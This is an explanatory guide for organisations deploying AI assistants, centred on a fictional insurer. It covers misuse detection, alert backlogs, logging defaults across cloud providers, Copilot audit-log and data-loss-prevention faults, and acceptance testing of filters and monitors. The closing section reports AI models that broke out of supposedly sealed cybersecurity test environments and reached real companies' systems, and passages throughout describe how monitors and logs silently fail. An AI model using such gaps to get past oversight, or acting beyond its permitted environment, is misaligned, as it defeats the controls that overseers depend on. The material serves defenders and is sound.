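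The opposite error is more worrying. If the attacker works in the insurer's own security team, the Safety Case goes to him or his colleagues, and he can report it as a false alarm. Under the June rule, someone at Anthropic could have read the conversation. Now the provider would have to notice the problem from the categories and dates alone. The insurer should send a copy of every case to someone outside the team, such as Haddad in internal audit.

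### What can fail on the customer's side

The provider writes the detection software, but the customer is responsible for most of the work around it. Much of that work can fail without an error message, although each failure leaves a sign that someone can find by checking.

| Step left to the customer | How it fails | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Set up every workspace | The phone app uses a workspace without EFS | No app conversations in the storage |
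| Let the scanner read the storage | An engineer tightens permissions or replaces a key, and the scanner loses access | The audit log shows no recent reads by the scanner |
| Send alerts to a person | Cases go to an unread mailbox | Nobody has opened the newest cases |
| Give reviewers authority | A reviewer confirms a theft but can't lock the account | Long delays between a finding and any action |
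| Report back | Reviewers treat a case as finished once they have read it | Cases with no reply after seven days |
| Keep the evidence | The storage deletes transcripts while their case is still open | Transcript numbers that lead to nothing |

Revoked access is the easiest of these to cause by accident. Security teams regularly remove permissions that seem unused, which is good practice, but a scanner's permission may seem unused if it reads the storage only occasionally. The insurer should not count on Anthropic or the cloud company to notice that scans have stopped and tell it, though they might. It can set its own alarm for any day the scanner reads nothing.

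Whether a reviewer has the authority to act is harder to check from a log. If only Novak's technical team can lock an account, a reviewer who spots a stolen password in the evening has to wait until morning for the account to be locked. She needs permission to lock an account for a few hours on her own judgement, and a promise that nobody will blame her for occasionally locking out an honest broker.

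### Forty alerts a day

Suppose the insurer's own monitor and the provider's monitor together raise 40 alerts a day, and each alert takes a reviewer 15 minutes, for a total of 10 hours. Brandt, who leads fraud prevention at the insurer, is supposed to have alerts answered day and night, but he can afford only one reviewer, for four hours a day. She clears 16 alerts, and the other 24 are added to the queue.

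If she always takes the oldest alert first, she needs $40t/16 = 2.5t$ days to clear the alerts that arrived in the first $t$ days. The last alert of day $t$ therefore waits $1.5t$ days.

| Alert arrives at the end of day | Alerts waiting | She reaches it on day | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 12.5 | 7.5 days |
| 10 | 240 | 25 | 15 days |
| 20 | 480 | 50 | 30 days |
| 30 | 720 | 75 | 45 days |

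By the end of the first week, a seven-day deadline for reporting back is impossible to meet. If the insurer deletes transcripts after 30 days, the minimum that Anthropic requires, the transcripts for alerts that arrive after day 20 will be gone before she opens the cases. She will find only a category, a date and a list of numbers.

The evidence can disappear even sooner. If a pattern took ten days to emerge, its first transcript is already ten days old when the alert arrives and will last only 20 more. For such patterns, the first transcript will be gone before anyone answers an alert that arrives after day 14.

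Brandt should look at the age of the oldest open alert, which rises from the first day. She would not see the problem in her own figures, because she clears 16 alerts every day.

He could have the reviewer take the newest alerts first. She would then see 16 of each day's alerts promptly, but nobody would ever see the other 24. Sorting by severity is better if the monitor's severity ratings are accurate. Hiring also works, but 10 staffed hours a day would only stop the queue from growing. With 12, the team could clear 48 alerts a day, eight more than arrive, and would finish a queue of 480 in 60 days.

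The easiest remedy may be to change a setting. If 25 of the 40 alerts come from brokers who reach the limit of thirty files an hour in their normal work, a separate limit for brokers would leave 15 alerts, which take three hours and 45 minutes and fit into the shift. The insurer can also exempt transcripts in open cases from deletion, as far as data protection law allows.

None of this covers the 20 hours a day when the reviewer is away. A thief who sets off an alert just after she goes home and keeps opening 30 files an hour will have opened 600 more by the time she returns. For this kind of alert, the software should lock the account at once and require a person to unlock it. An honest broker who is locked out would lose part of a morning, so the insurer should give brokers a number to call. An alert about a pattern that has built up over three weeks can usually wait until the next shift.

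### Customers' case and critics' doubts

Customers had good reasons to want this division. Many are not allowed to show outsiders privileged legal material, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, and they already employ people trained and cleared to read them. Wells Fargo's head of information security said in Anthropic's announcement that the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The customer's reviewers also have context that the provider lacks. For example, they may know that a broker has just taken over a colleague's clients.

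In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, a member of OpenAI's staff, rejects the assumption that safety requires broad access to users' data. He argues that encryption and verifiable hardware can improve both safety and privacy. This argument has some merit even on safety grounds alone, because a 30-day retention rule makes nobody safer if it leads a bank to choose another model with zero retention and no cross-session monitoring.

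Gogia criticizes zero data retention for moving the burden of investigation without removing it. He considers the technology feasible and thinks verification is the hard part. He also told CBINEWS that Private Safety Processing detects misuse but is not a forensic record for the enterprise, and that OpenAI has not claimed it is one. A customer that treats it as a forensic record would discover the mistake during its first serious investigation.

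The burden depends on the customer's size. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 organisations, including a quarter of the Fortune 100. Help Net Security describes this as feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. A bank with an overnight security team can add a few cases to its queue, but the insurer has only Brandt and four hours a day. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial". That is believable because, at 10 kilobytes per message, the insurer would produce about a gigabyte a day and keep 30 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The reviewers' ten hours a day would cost far more than the storage.

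Separate storage may also make it harder to recognise one attack on many customers. If someone steals passwords from five companies and does a fifth of his work at each, each company's storage holds only a fifth of the pattern. A provider that held all the data could look for the whole pattern. With separate storage, the provider might notice five alerts of the same category in one week, but it couldn't compare the conversations behind them, and if the five parts are small enough, there will be no alerts.

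The new division is probably better than the June rule for large regulated firms, because they can do the work and many could not have used the models otherwise. A small deployer may be better off paying a security company to review its cases, if its contracts and the law allow that company to read them. If the deployer can neither staff the queue nor hire someone to do it, the detection will still run, but nobody will act on what it finds.

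## Turning on logs and keeping them

Reviewers who open alerts and staff at the insurer who answer complaints need a record of what happened. The log is supposed to provide it, but it can grow every day and still lack the details they need.

### What an entry has to contain

Suppose that at 21:40 on 3 March the assistant gives Ms Adler's address to someone on the website. She has an open claim with the insurer and has moved to get away from her husband. On 12 May, 70 days later, he appears at her door and she complains. Haddad, who works in internal audit, has to find out what happened.

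| Missing from the log entry | What Haddad can't find out |
|---|---|
| Incoming message | Whether the person asked for the address or the assistant volunteered it |
| Reply | Whether the assistant gave the address at all |
| User or account | Who received it |
| Time | Whether this happened before or after the last software update |
| Requests to other software (tool calls) | Whether the assistant looked up the claims file or the person pasted the address into the chat |
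| Documents read | Whose files the assistant opened, and whether an uploaded letter contained instructions for it |
| Model version | Whether the model in use today is the one that made the mistake |
| Filter version and settings | Whether the filter was supposed to block addresses that night |
| Filter's decision | Whether the filter checked the reply and passed it, or never received it |

The settings page shows only the current settings, but because anyone can check it, settings are easy to leave out of the logs. If Osei loosened the filter in February and Novak tightened it again in April, Haddad would find a strict filter in May and wrongly conclude that it had been strict in March.

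A log may also record only what the filter blocked. A reply that the filter wrongly passed then looks the same as one that never reached it, so Haddad can't tell whether the insurer needs to improve the filter or connect it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) proposes a *Decision Trace*, which records the responsibility each safety decision belongs to, the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome, including when the decision is to let a message pass. The paper's experiments test how well several checks work together around small language models, not how much the traces help an investigator. At 100 bytes per decision, though, recording 100,000 decisions a day would take the insurer only 10 megabytes.

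### What suppliers record by default

Once a deployer turns on the Bedrock log, its entries are fairly full. AWS lists the time, the model, the request and the reply among the fields that Bedrock fills in itself. Bedrock also records who made the call, but for a public chat the caller is the insurer's own website software, so all 80,000 daily website messages could carry the same identity. To connect a message with a customer, Novak has to have the software add the customer's account number as a tag. AWS's list has no separate field for the filter's version or its decision, so he should record those as well.

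When Bedrock logs requests, it puts anything over 100 KB into separate files in Amazon's S3 storage. If the insurer sends its log only to CloudWatch, the other destination AWS offers, it will probably lose the text of its longest requests, which are the most likely to contain whole claims files.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a customer can turn on logging without recording any conversations. According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, Azure automatically keeps usage figures and a record of administrative operations, but stores more detailed resource logs only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting. Even then, Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* says, the default logging on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, leaves out inputs and outputs. To get those, the customer must route the traffic through a separate product, API Management, and turn on logging of prompts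 and replies there. Microsoft splits messages over 32 KB into numbered pieces and limits each message to 2 MB.

Google logs the caller's account and network address separately from prompts and replies, and the log with the prompts and replies doesn't identify the caller, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. The customer has to enable both logs, as Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* and *Log and share requests and responses* confirm. Haddad would then have to match the entries, and timestamps alone often won't be enough because the insurer receives more than one message a second on average. If Novak's software uses a standard API key, even the caller log lists every request under a single shared account.

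Google also lets customers log only a sample of requests to save storage. Google Cloud's example configuration for fine-tuned models sets the share at 0.5, so an engineer who copies it will log only half the requests. If Google selects each request independently, a conversation with six requests has a 1 in 64 chance of being logged in full. The log has a field for the model version, but for Gemini models it often contains just "default", which won't help Haddad identify the model that was running in March.

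Finished software doesn't necessarily remove this work. IT Brief New Zealand reports that an administrator of Gemini Enterprise, Google's ready-made assistant for companies, must turn on prompt and response logging in one place and the record of data access in another. A log that goes to someone else can also falsely reassure a deployer. In July 2026, Google's documentation described how customers using certain Anthropic models could share their prompts and replies with Anthropic in real time without turning on their own log. The insurer could therefore have sent Anthropic every conversation without keeping a copy.

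OpenAI stores more by default. It keeps *abuse-monitoring logs*, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Its Responses API, an interface for building applications on its models, stores responses for at least 30 days. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents creates traces, step-by-step records of what an agent did, unless the developer turns them off. But OpenAI retains nothing from its moderation service, so the score that led the insurer to block or pass a message is lost unless the insurer's software saves it.

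OpenAI has a separate Compliance Logs Platform for business customers of ChatGPT. In December 2025 OpenAI added records of administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of its coding tool, Codex, to the platform. The platform keeps data for 30 days, and OpenAI tells customers who need it for longer to download it continuously. If the insurer's download job breaks and nobody notices for 40 days, the records from the first ten days are permanently lost.

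In its advice on safeguards, Anthropic leaves most of the record-keeping to the customer. It suggests storing an ID with every call so that the customer can find particular content later, and it tells Bedrock customers to turn on their own storage for prompts and replies. The storage that Anthropic's monitoring scans is a poor substitute, because the insurer's staff may not be able to read the records in it.

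| Product | Kept without action | Left to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | No log of model calls | Turn on the log, choose storage, add customer IDs and filter decisions |
| Azure OpenAI | Usage figures, administrative operations | Create a diagnostic setting; use API Management for prompts and replies |
| Google's agent platform | Administrative changes | Enable one log for callers and another for content; log every request |
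| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days; some responses; agent traces | Save moderation results; keep its own long-term log |
| ChatGPT for business | Compliance logs for 30 days | Download them continuously |
| Anthropic API | Depends on the model and retention terms | Store IDs, prompts and replies |

### Provider copies that expire or never exist

If the insurer's own log fails, Novak may assume that the provider has a copy. By default, OpenAI may have one in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it keeps those logs to enforce its own policies, and the insurer shouldn't count on getting them.

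Under zero data retention, that copy of the conversation doesn't exist. OpenAI leaves customer content out of its abuse-monitoring logs and treats the setting that stores responses as off, even when the customer's software turns it on. Agent traces are unavailable too. If the insurer's lawyers obtained zero data retention to protect medical reports and nobody told Novak, his software could keep turning the setting on with no effect. OpenAI also makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. The insurer would need its own records to meet those responsibilities.

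Even an ordinary 30-day copy would have expired 40 days before Ms Adler complained. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to the insurer's pricing system, not this chat, but Lind, the data protection officer, might reasonably use it for both. If complaints arrived evenly over the six months after an incident, the provider's copy would still exist for only about one in six of them.

Some longer retention periods are also slightly shorter than six months. Microsoft offers audit logs for AI applications made by other companies as a paid extra and keeps them for 180 days. Six calendar months have 181 to 184 days, so a deployer required to keep logs for six months would have to copy them before Microsoft deletes them.

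### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, requires much less work. If an organisation has auditing enabled, Microsoft automatically records who used Copilot, when, and which files it accessed for them. The record also includes the model version and whether Microsoft detected an attempted jailbreak. It identifies messages by number but leaves out their text, as CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains. The list of files, often the most useful part of such a record, was unreliable for a time in 2025.

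Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, discovered the problem by accident on 4 July 2025, when he was trying to produce log entries to test a feature his company was developing and noticed that some were missing. When he asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it, but if he also asked for no link to the file, he got the summary and no record of the access. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes this as a way for a dishonest employee to read files undetected. It could also happen without bad intent, since a person may just not want a link.

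Korman reported the fault to Microsoft the same day. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, while Microsoft's tracking system still listed the problem as one its staff were trying to reproduce. Microsoft later told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish his findings the next day. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and declined to give it a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it did not plan to tell customers.

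The fault was at least a year old. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had shown it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Most of what is public about Microsoft's handling of the case comes from Korman, whose company sells security products, and heise largely retells his account. But Microsoft fixed the fault and rated it important, so there is little reason to doubt that entries were missing, though how many is unknown. Neither account mentions old records being restored, so an organisation investigating a leak from early 2025 may still be unknowingly relying on an incomplete log.

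Even a careful deployer could have missed this gap. Suppose the insurer had turned auditing on, kept the entries for years and had Haddad test them every month. He would have asked Copilot to summarise a file, found the entry and recorded a pass. He would have discovered the gap only if he had happened to ask for a summary without a link. Microsoft knew enough to warn him and, by Korman's account, chose not to.

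A similar gap appeared within weeks in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft did not log four kinds of administrative change that its documentation listed as logged. These changes included removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the log of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could have done both, published the agent and extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation.

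Microsoft had fixed all four by early October. By November, Knowles's team at the monitoring company Datadog found that Microsoft was again logging two of them only sometimes or not at all. Those two would have revealed the attack just described. In March 2026 Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. An outsider can't tell who is right, but a customer who tested the log only in October would have missed the change Datadog reported.

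The best protection is a second record from a system that doesn't depend on the first. The insurer's claims system can count every file it sends to the assistant. If it counts 412 in a day and the assistant's log lists 398, 14 entries are missing, and Haddad can find out which without knowing anything about the fault. Two logs from the same supplier may not help. For example, when Copilot opens a file, Microsoft intentionally records this as a Copilot interaction and not as ordinary access by the user, so if the Copilot entry is missing, no other entry shows that the file was opened.

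### Storage and search

Cost is seldom a good reason to keep too little in the logs. At 4 KB for each message with its reply, 100,000 messages a day take up 0.4 gigabytes, or 73 gigabytes over six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. If customers also send 2,000 photographs a day at 3 megabytes each, those add about 1.1 terabytes over six months. But the claims system already stores the photographs, so the log needs only a reference to each one, provided that nobody can replace the stored photograph.

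Finding the right message is harder. Six months of traffic contains about 18 million messages. Reading one every ten seconds would take roughly 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. With an account number and a date, Haddad might have to read only a dozen. If Novak never added account numbers to the log, Haddad could search for Ms Adler's address instead, but he would miss the reply if the assistant wrote "Mill St" and he typed "Mill Street".

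### The people in the log

A log that lets Haddad reconstruct everything also puts medical reports, bank details and messages from people in despair in one searchable place. The claims system restricts who can open Ms Adler's file, but if its contents are also in a log that every engineer can read, an engineer who knows her husband can find her address there without the assistant's help.

Suppliers of logging software have set different defaults for storing prompts and replies. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, an add-on that records an agent's activity, stores them unless the developer turns this off, although according to its documentation they may contain highly sensitive data. Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, treated them as personal data in versions before 3.0 and left them out unless the developer chose to include them. Neither default suits everyone, and a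 new version may start collecting medical reports or stop recording evidence, so Novak should check what the log contains after each upgrade.

Redaction removes personal details before the software stores a message. If it replaces every bank account number with the words "account number", Haddad can see that a reply contained one but not whose it was. The software could instead replace each number with its own fixed code, so that Haddad can compare the code in the reply with a particular customer's. Scrambling the number with a simple formula isn't enough to hide it, because a computer that tries a billion numbers a second would go through all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in ten seconds. The scrambling therefore needs a secret key that the insurer stores elsewhere.

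Redaction also misses some personal data. If 2,000 messages a day contain an account number and the software recognises 95% of them, 100 a day will enter the log unredacted, or more than 18,000 in six months. Access to the log therefore still needs to be restricted. Lind could let only a few people search it, require a reason for each search and record the searches. Someone would have to read that record occasionally, preferably someone who isn't allowed to search the log.

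The insurer could also encrypt the text of conversations with a key that Lind controls and leave times, account codes and filter decisions readable to Novak. He could then check that the log is running without reading what customers wrote. Microsoft does something similar in Security Copilot, its assistant for security teams, by keeping activity data in the audit log and showing prompts and replies in another tool. If only Lind can unlock the text, a reviewer trying to stop a thief while she is asleep will have to act without it, so she needs a deputy.

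An investigator wants a log that nobody can alter, but a customer may have a right to have her data erased. Encrypting each customer's messages with a different key would help, because the insurer could destroy one key and make that customer's text unreadable in every copy without changing the other entries. Deleting text from a supplier's system may be harder. In *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that they cannot select and delete sensitive data that an agent's traces captured by mistake. This is one user's undated complaint, and OpenAI may have changed the feature since, but the insurer should try deleting a test record before it stores real ones there.

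Lind can also delete the text of conversations sooner than the other logged data. If she deletes the text after 90 days and keeps 200 bytes of other data on each message for six months, that other data takes up less than 4 gigabytes and contains no medical reports. Before doing the same for the pricing system, she would have to establish which records count as the logs that the AI Act requires the insurer to keep.

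With this rule, Haddad could still have read the conversation about Ms Adler when she complained after 70 days. If she had complained after 120 days, he could have shown that a particular account opened her file at 21:40 and that the filter passed the reply, but not that the reply contained her address. Keeping all the text for six months would preserve that evidence, but it would also mean keeping every other customer's conversations for another three months. It may be better to keep the text longer only for conversations in which the assistant opened a claims file, because those are the ones where it had someone's address to disclose.

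## Testing the installation, at launch and after changes

Lind's retention rule helps only if conversations reach the log. To check whether they reach the log, the filter and the monitor, Haddad needs an *acceptance test*, which a buyer performs on an installation before relying on it.

In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice of this kind for highly capable AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) tells organisations to test their controls before deploying them, including by trying to break them, and to run drills for incidents. The agencies wrote mainly for companies that train or evaluate such agents, but say that the practices may also apply to deployers. The insurer's chat is a much simpler system, so the same tests take less work to run.

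### The acceptance test

Haddad starts by listing every route that traffic takes. The cloud company's usage figures are a better source for this than the settings page, which shows only the routes someone remembered to connect. If the usage figures show about 100,000 messages a day and the log shows 80,000, a route is missing. His finished list has the website, the phone app, uploaded letters, and the claims files the assistant reads.

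He then sends test items down each route, each marked with a code so that he can find it later. The items are harmless but resemble something a tool should catch, such as a letter containing an invented neighbour's bank details. The code should go in the test customer's name, not in the suspicious text, because otherwise a filter that blocked only the code would pass the test.

For each item, Haddad checks that the filter acts and that the log records the item and the filter's decision. For the monitor, he also checks that the alert arrives and that the person responsible decides how to respond. He shouldn't warn her beforehand.

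A refusal in a test chat doesn't prove that the filter works. If Haddad asks for a neighbour's account number and the assistant refuses, the model may have refused by itself, and the filter may never have received the reply. Novak can check the filter in a copy of the system by replacing the model with a few lines of code that always return the same forbidden reply.

Timing the whole path often reveals unintended delays. Suppose the claims system automatically locks an account when the monitor raises an alert, and Haddad tests this at night with invented files.

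| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The test account opens its thirtieth file within an hour |
| 02:04 | The last entry reaches the log |
| 03:00 | The monitor makes its hourly count |
| 03:01 | The claims system locks the account and the alert goes out |
| 09:10 | The reviewer opens the alert |
| 09:25 | She decides whether to unlock the account |

A thief whose software opened ten files a minute could have opened another 610 before the lock took effect. The log caused only four minutes of the delay, and waiting for the hourly count caused 56. Novak could run the count every five minutes instead. The lock would have stopped the thief at 03:01, but an honest broker locked out at that time would have waited more than six hours for someone to release it.

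The last part of the test is to switch each tool off, preferably in the copy of the system, and send the items again. If a forbidden reply still reaches the test customer, the filter fails open. If the log is off, the monitor counts zero opened files, the same as on a night when no files were opened, so nobody may notice the outage unless someone has set an alarm for missing data. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the three agencies also call for shutdown policies for when a monitor stops working, and for a check that monitors and logging function before agents restart. The insurer needs a similar check because Novak could forget to switch something back on, so Haddad should finish by sending one more item down each route.

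### What a clean result proves

One test item is enough to test a connection that either works or doesn't, but many faults are partial. If ten servers share the app's traffic equally and one still runs old software that skips the log, a single item has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Haddad would need 29 items for a 95% chance.

If a tool misses a share $p$ of items, the chance that $n$ independent tests show no misses is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% miss rate and 300 tests, that chance is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A tool that missed 1% or more would therefore rarely pass all 300 tests, so if it does, Haddad can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. To get below 0.1%, he would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

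Even a rate just below 1% could mean almost 200 unlogged app messages a day. When two systems count the same thing, comparing their totals is better than sampling, because the totals include every item.

The filter's recall is 90%, so Haddad should expect it to miss about 30 of 300 realistic harmful messages. If it misses none, he probably chose easy messages. With 30 misses, he could estimate the true miss rate at roughly 7% to 14%.

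The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Haddad would learn little more from 300 copies of one sentence than from one copy. If he writes ten sentences and varies each in thirty ways, and all the variants of a sentence pass or fail together, he effectively has ten tests, and a clean result only puts the miss rate below 26%. The result applies only to inputs like those he tested. If none of the 300 messages were in Polish, he would not know the filter's miss rate in Polish. If 60 were in Polish and the filter caught them all, that rate could still be almost 5%.

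A provider's tests of its model can't replace tests of the installation. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which applications became less safe after harmless-looking additional training, the addition of a component that retrieves documents, or small changes to standing instructions. The paper, most of whose authors work at Singapore's government technology agency, recommends testing the whole application as a *black box*, which means testers send it inputs and judge the outputs without looking at the parts inside.

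A pilot tested two public-facing chatbots before launch with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. Because there were 21 harder prompts for every basic one, the larger set contains far fewer than 33,600 independent tests. The pilot found risks early enough for the development teams to address them. The account gives no scores from before and after the fixes, so the pilot is stronger evidence that such testing is practical than of how much it reduces harm.

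Goh and colleagues also advise testers to "evaluate the evaluator". Teams often use another AI model to judge thousands of replies, and if it overlooks one bad reply in ten, an application with 50 failures will appear to have 45. Testers can measure this error by having people judge a sample of the replies. Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score "does not imply zero risk", while a poor one may be tolerable if other measures, such as a login, make attacks less likely.

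One of their recommendations is to give testers a single access point for the entire application, which makes automated testing much easier. But if no customer uses that access point, the insurer's assistant could pass every test while the phone app remains unconnected. Haddad should therefore send at least some test items through the real website and app.

### Copilot's two unprotected folders

In early 2026 a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed how a protection can work in one place and fail in another. Companies can label emails as confidential and set a *data loss prevention* policy, a rule that restricts what software may do with the labelled material. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a notice in which Microsoft told administrators that Copilot's chat was summarising some confidential emails despite the labels and a configured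 policy. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* places the fault in the chat's "work tab".

The cause was an error in Microsoft's code, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* explains that the error let Copilot use emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but other folders did not appear to be affected. A careful administrator could have asked Copilot to summarise a confidential email in her inbox, seen it decline, and reasonably concluded that the policy worked. To find the fault, she would have had to test each folder separately.

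Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft's advisory is dated 3 February. Microsoft had publicly confirmed the fault by 20 February, when *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) covered it. The company later said it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers. As with the gap in Copilot's audit log, people outside Microsoft noticed the fault before Microsoft announced it.

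Microsoft stressed that nobody had seen information they weren't already authorised to see, according to Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026). This makes the fault less serious than a leak to strangers. But these customers had set the policy to keep Copilot away from the text, whoever was asking, and the policy failed. A summary is also easy to paste into another document, where a colleague may not know it came from a confidential email.

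### Changes that undo a working tool

An installation that passes every test at launch can stop working later because of a change outside its safety settings. The first person to learn of that change often has no reason to think about filters or monitors.

| Change | What may go wrong | Who learns of it first |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model | The filter handles the new model's replies badly | The provider, then whoever reads its notices |
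| The provider retires a filter version | Calls to the old version fail, and messages pass unchecked | The provider, then whoever reads its notices |
| The insurer adds a chat on a messaging service | None of the three tools receives the new traffic | The marketing team |
| Customers begin writing in another language | The filter catches less | Customer care |
| A key that one program uses to access another expires | The monitor can no longer read the log | Possibly nobody, until someone reads the error messages |
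| The reviewer leaves | Alerts go to an unread mailbox | The personnel department |

The insurer's table of owners lists Novak as responsible for maintaining all three tools, but he can't recheck them after a change he hasn't heard about. The marketing team should therefore have to get Haddad's test result before opening a new channel, and the personnel department should tell Brandt when someone who answers alerts resigns. Keys have known expiry dates, so Novak can put those in a calendar.

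Someone also has to keep reading suppliers' notices, including revised ones. In one notice, Microsoft announced a control that stops Copilot from using emails from external or untrusted domains. An administrator has to enable it, and Microsoft moved the start of its general release from late January to early June 2027. If the insurer had planned to rely on the finished control from February, it would have to delay the project, use the preview version, or go without it.

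Small risks accumulate when nobody tests after updates. Suppose each software update has a 2% chance of disconnecting the monitor from the phone app. After 20 untested updates, the chance that at least one has disconnected it is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. At one update a week, 20 updates take less than five months. If the filter and the log each have a separate 2% risk per update, the chance that an update has disconnected at least one of the three tools is about 70%. These figures depend heavily on the 2%, which is invented. At 0.5% per update, the chance for the monitor alone would be about 10%.

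A short test after every update prevents this accumulation, because Novak can repair a broken connection before the next update. It also makes the cause of a failure easier to find. If the previous test passed and this one fails, the latest update probably caused it, whereas after 20 untested updates any of them could be responsible. Sending a few marked items down each route takes minutes once Novak has automated it, so the insurer can keep the full acceptance test for larger changes, such as a new model or channel.

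### A regular test signal

Some failures, such as an expired key, happen when the insurer hasn't updated anything, so the insurer also needs a scheduled test. Once a day, at a random time, a program could have each test account on the website and the app open thirty invented files, then wait for the alerts.

With a daily test alert, silence is evidence that the monitor may be disconnected, even if real alerts are rare. Suppose a working monitor delivers the test alert 99% of the time, and Haddad initially thinks there is a 2% chance that someone has disconnected the monitor. One missing test alert raises that chance to about 67%, and a second raises it to 99.5%, if a working monitor's failures are independent.

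The same method works for filters. If the app lost its filter, about 20 harmful messages a day would go unchecked, assuming the insurer's 100 daily harmful messages are spread evenly across its traffic. A monthly test would find the fault after 15 days on average, when about 300 harmful messages had gone unchecked, while a daily test would find it after half a day, when about ten had.

The program that notices a missing test alert shouldn't run on the same system as the monitor, because one expired key could then stop both. Reviewers who see a test alert every day may start archiving them unread, so Haddad should occasionally send one that looks real. He should also vary the route, language and document type used in the tests. A daily test of Copilot's email policy that used only the inbox would have passed every day in January.

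Model providers need such signals too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its own filters against biological misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking filters were off for all traffic from outside vendors whose workers give feedback on its models. This traffic included roughly 133 million exchanges involving about 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they flagged, so the record could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Sending one marked item a day through that route could have exposed the gap within a day, if someone had been checking for the result.

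### Isolation that nobody verified

Professional AI testers also relied on settings they hadn't checked. AI laboratories test whether their models can break into computers, usually in an environment sealed off from the internet. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models had reached real organisations' systems during such tests. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes all four companies' cases to a misconfigured environment at the same contractor, the Israeli startup Irregular.

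Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false. OpenAI (2026) says its tests were also supposed to be isolated. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular normally checks that the invented target company doesn't share its name with a real one, but in this case its check missed a little-known website. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive later said the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected this the same day.

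Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which models had broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response to his questions suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, while preparing material for the outside evaluator METR.

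The other laboratories learned of their cases from the contractor, Irregular. It notified OpenAI on 29 July and told Google at the end of July about tests from May, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta also heard from Irregular. The company would not tell Martin (2026) whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

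The open internet connection was much easier to find than the rare incidents it led to. Someone could have tried to load a public web page from inside the environment before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped to surface the problem sooner. Irregular argues that the incidents were hard to notice because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This is true for anyone reading transcripts, since a reviewer who picked 300 at random would have had at most a 3% chance of including an affected one.

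Monitoring during the tests could have helped too. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days in. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

Irregular says that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so loading a web page would not have been enough to identify a fault. An open connection is a fault only if the two companies have agreed that the environment should be sealed, so the tester needs that agreement in writing. Irregular now plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, and to revalidate tests before each run.

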